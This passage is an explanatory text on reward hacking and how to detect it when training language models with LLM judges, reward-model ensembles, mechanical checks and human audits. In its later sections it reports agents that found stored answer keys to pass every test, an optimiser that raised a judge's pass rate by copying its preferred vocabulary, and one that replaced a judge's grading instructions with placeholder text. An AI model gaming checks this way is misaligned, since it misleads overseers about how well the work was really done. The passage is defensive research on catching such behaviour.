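If all the judges' errors were independent, the unanimous panel would accept only 12.5% at first. The majority rule ends up worse than a single judge because it removes the random rejections that would have stopped some wrong answers.

Requiring unanimity works if at least one judge rejects plausible mistakes. If one of the three judges accepted only 1% of them, the panel could accept no more than 1%, however easily the other two were fooled. The argument therefore applies only to panels whose members all tend to accept plausible mistakes.

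Zhou's panel contained only LLM judges, but it is reasonable to infer that the result extends to scalar reward models, since they often score presentation above correctness, as they did on RM-Bench's hard pairs. A reward model trained on enough human corrections of plausible mistakes might not share this bias, which would make it useful on a panel, but nobody seems to have repeated Zhou's experiment with one.

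### Judges that answer first

A judge that must write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's has a different source of error. In Zhou's test, such a judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, while a judge told only to recompute the solution accepted 71.9%.

A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% on these questions. The judge told to recompute had a false acceptance rate of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced it.

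Answering the question itself before judging also helped a Llama judge, which then accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers. The gains were smaller on programming problems. Zhou had an 8B judge select from 16 programs per problem and measured how far its approval rate exceeded the true success rate. The gap was 38 percentage points normally and 23 when the judge first worked out its own solution.

A developer could use such a judge as the second scorer alongside a reward model on questions with short answers. The judge's mistakes would depend on whether it can solve the problem rather than on how the response looks.

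### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models combines scorers of the same kind. A cautious ensemble can penalise disagreement as well as averaging the scores. Suppose three reward models score one response at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 and another at 2.4, 1.5 and 0.3. The second has the higher average, but a rule that uses the lowest score would choose the first (0.9 against 0.3). Penalising disagreement helps when the models extrapolate differently on unfamiliar text.

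*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that ensembles were effective against overoptimisation in experiments that used synthetic labels in place of human ones. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles with human preferences and found that they reduced overoptimisation, but the policy still exploited errors that all the members shared.

Some reward model ensembles start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, while others use models that were also pretrained separately. According to *Helping or Herding?*, the first kind can capture uncertainty from a limited number of preference pairs, but not uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

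*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable level as the ensemble grows, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best under their biased average.

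Suppose every reward model overrates vague responses by 0.3 and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging four models reduces the random part to 0.3, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.15. The bias stays at 0.3, so the larger ensemble prefers vague responses more consistently.

*UMM-RM* (2025) summarises ensemble designs that need less compute than running several separate models. Some put several scoring layers on one shared model. Others train a small set of extra weights for each ensemble member, a technique called LoRA, or average the weights of several reward models into one. One comparison found that LoRA ensembles limited overoptimisation better than separate scoring layers. This would make sense if members that share fewer weights also share fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge may add more to a reward model than a second reward model from the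 same series.

### Checks outside both scorers

If two scorers share a mistake, only information from outside them can reveal it. A developer can compare responses with an answer key if there is one, or run tests on code to catch errors that a panel of judges may miss. In Zhou's programming test, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent, and running the programs showed that they failed.

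These checks can replace the scorer on some prompts or serve only as an audit. An audit works best if its answers never enter training. The developer can then compare the scorers' approval with true accuracy after each round and stop training if the two diverge.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that mechanical checks should have authority over the judge. Wahi ran systems, mainly for reviewing contracts, in which one language model rewrote prompts and another judged the results. In the resulting design, a failed mechanical check overrides the judge's approval. Although the systems changed prompts rather than weights, they too could improve a score without improving the work. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi describes a change that raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary.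 The system became no more precise at finding defects.

Mechanical checks can fail too. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's grading instructions with placeholder text. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. That default happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores were, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi now keeps the answers out of the agents' reach and detects cheating by including test cases that no honest agent can pass.

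Open-ended responses usually need human audits, which can be fairly small. If people check 200 randomly chosen pairs on which the scorers agree, the estimated label accuracy has a standard error of two to three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 92% accuracy from 82%. The sample should come from the latest round, because the scorers may share more mistakes as the policy changes.

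The quality of the human checking also matters. Liu and colleagues compared ways of labelling data for a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. People who judge quickly by appearance may miss the same plausible mistakes as the scorers, so auditors need the time and tools to check the facts.
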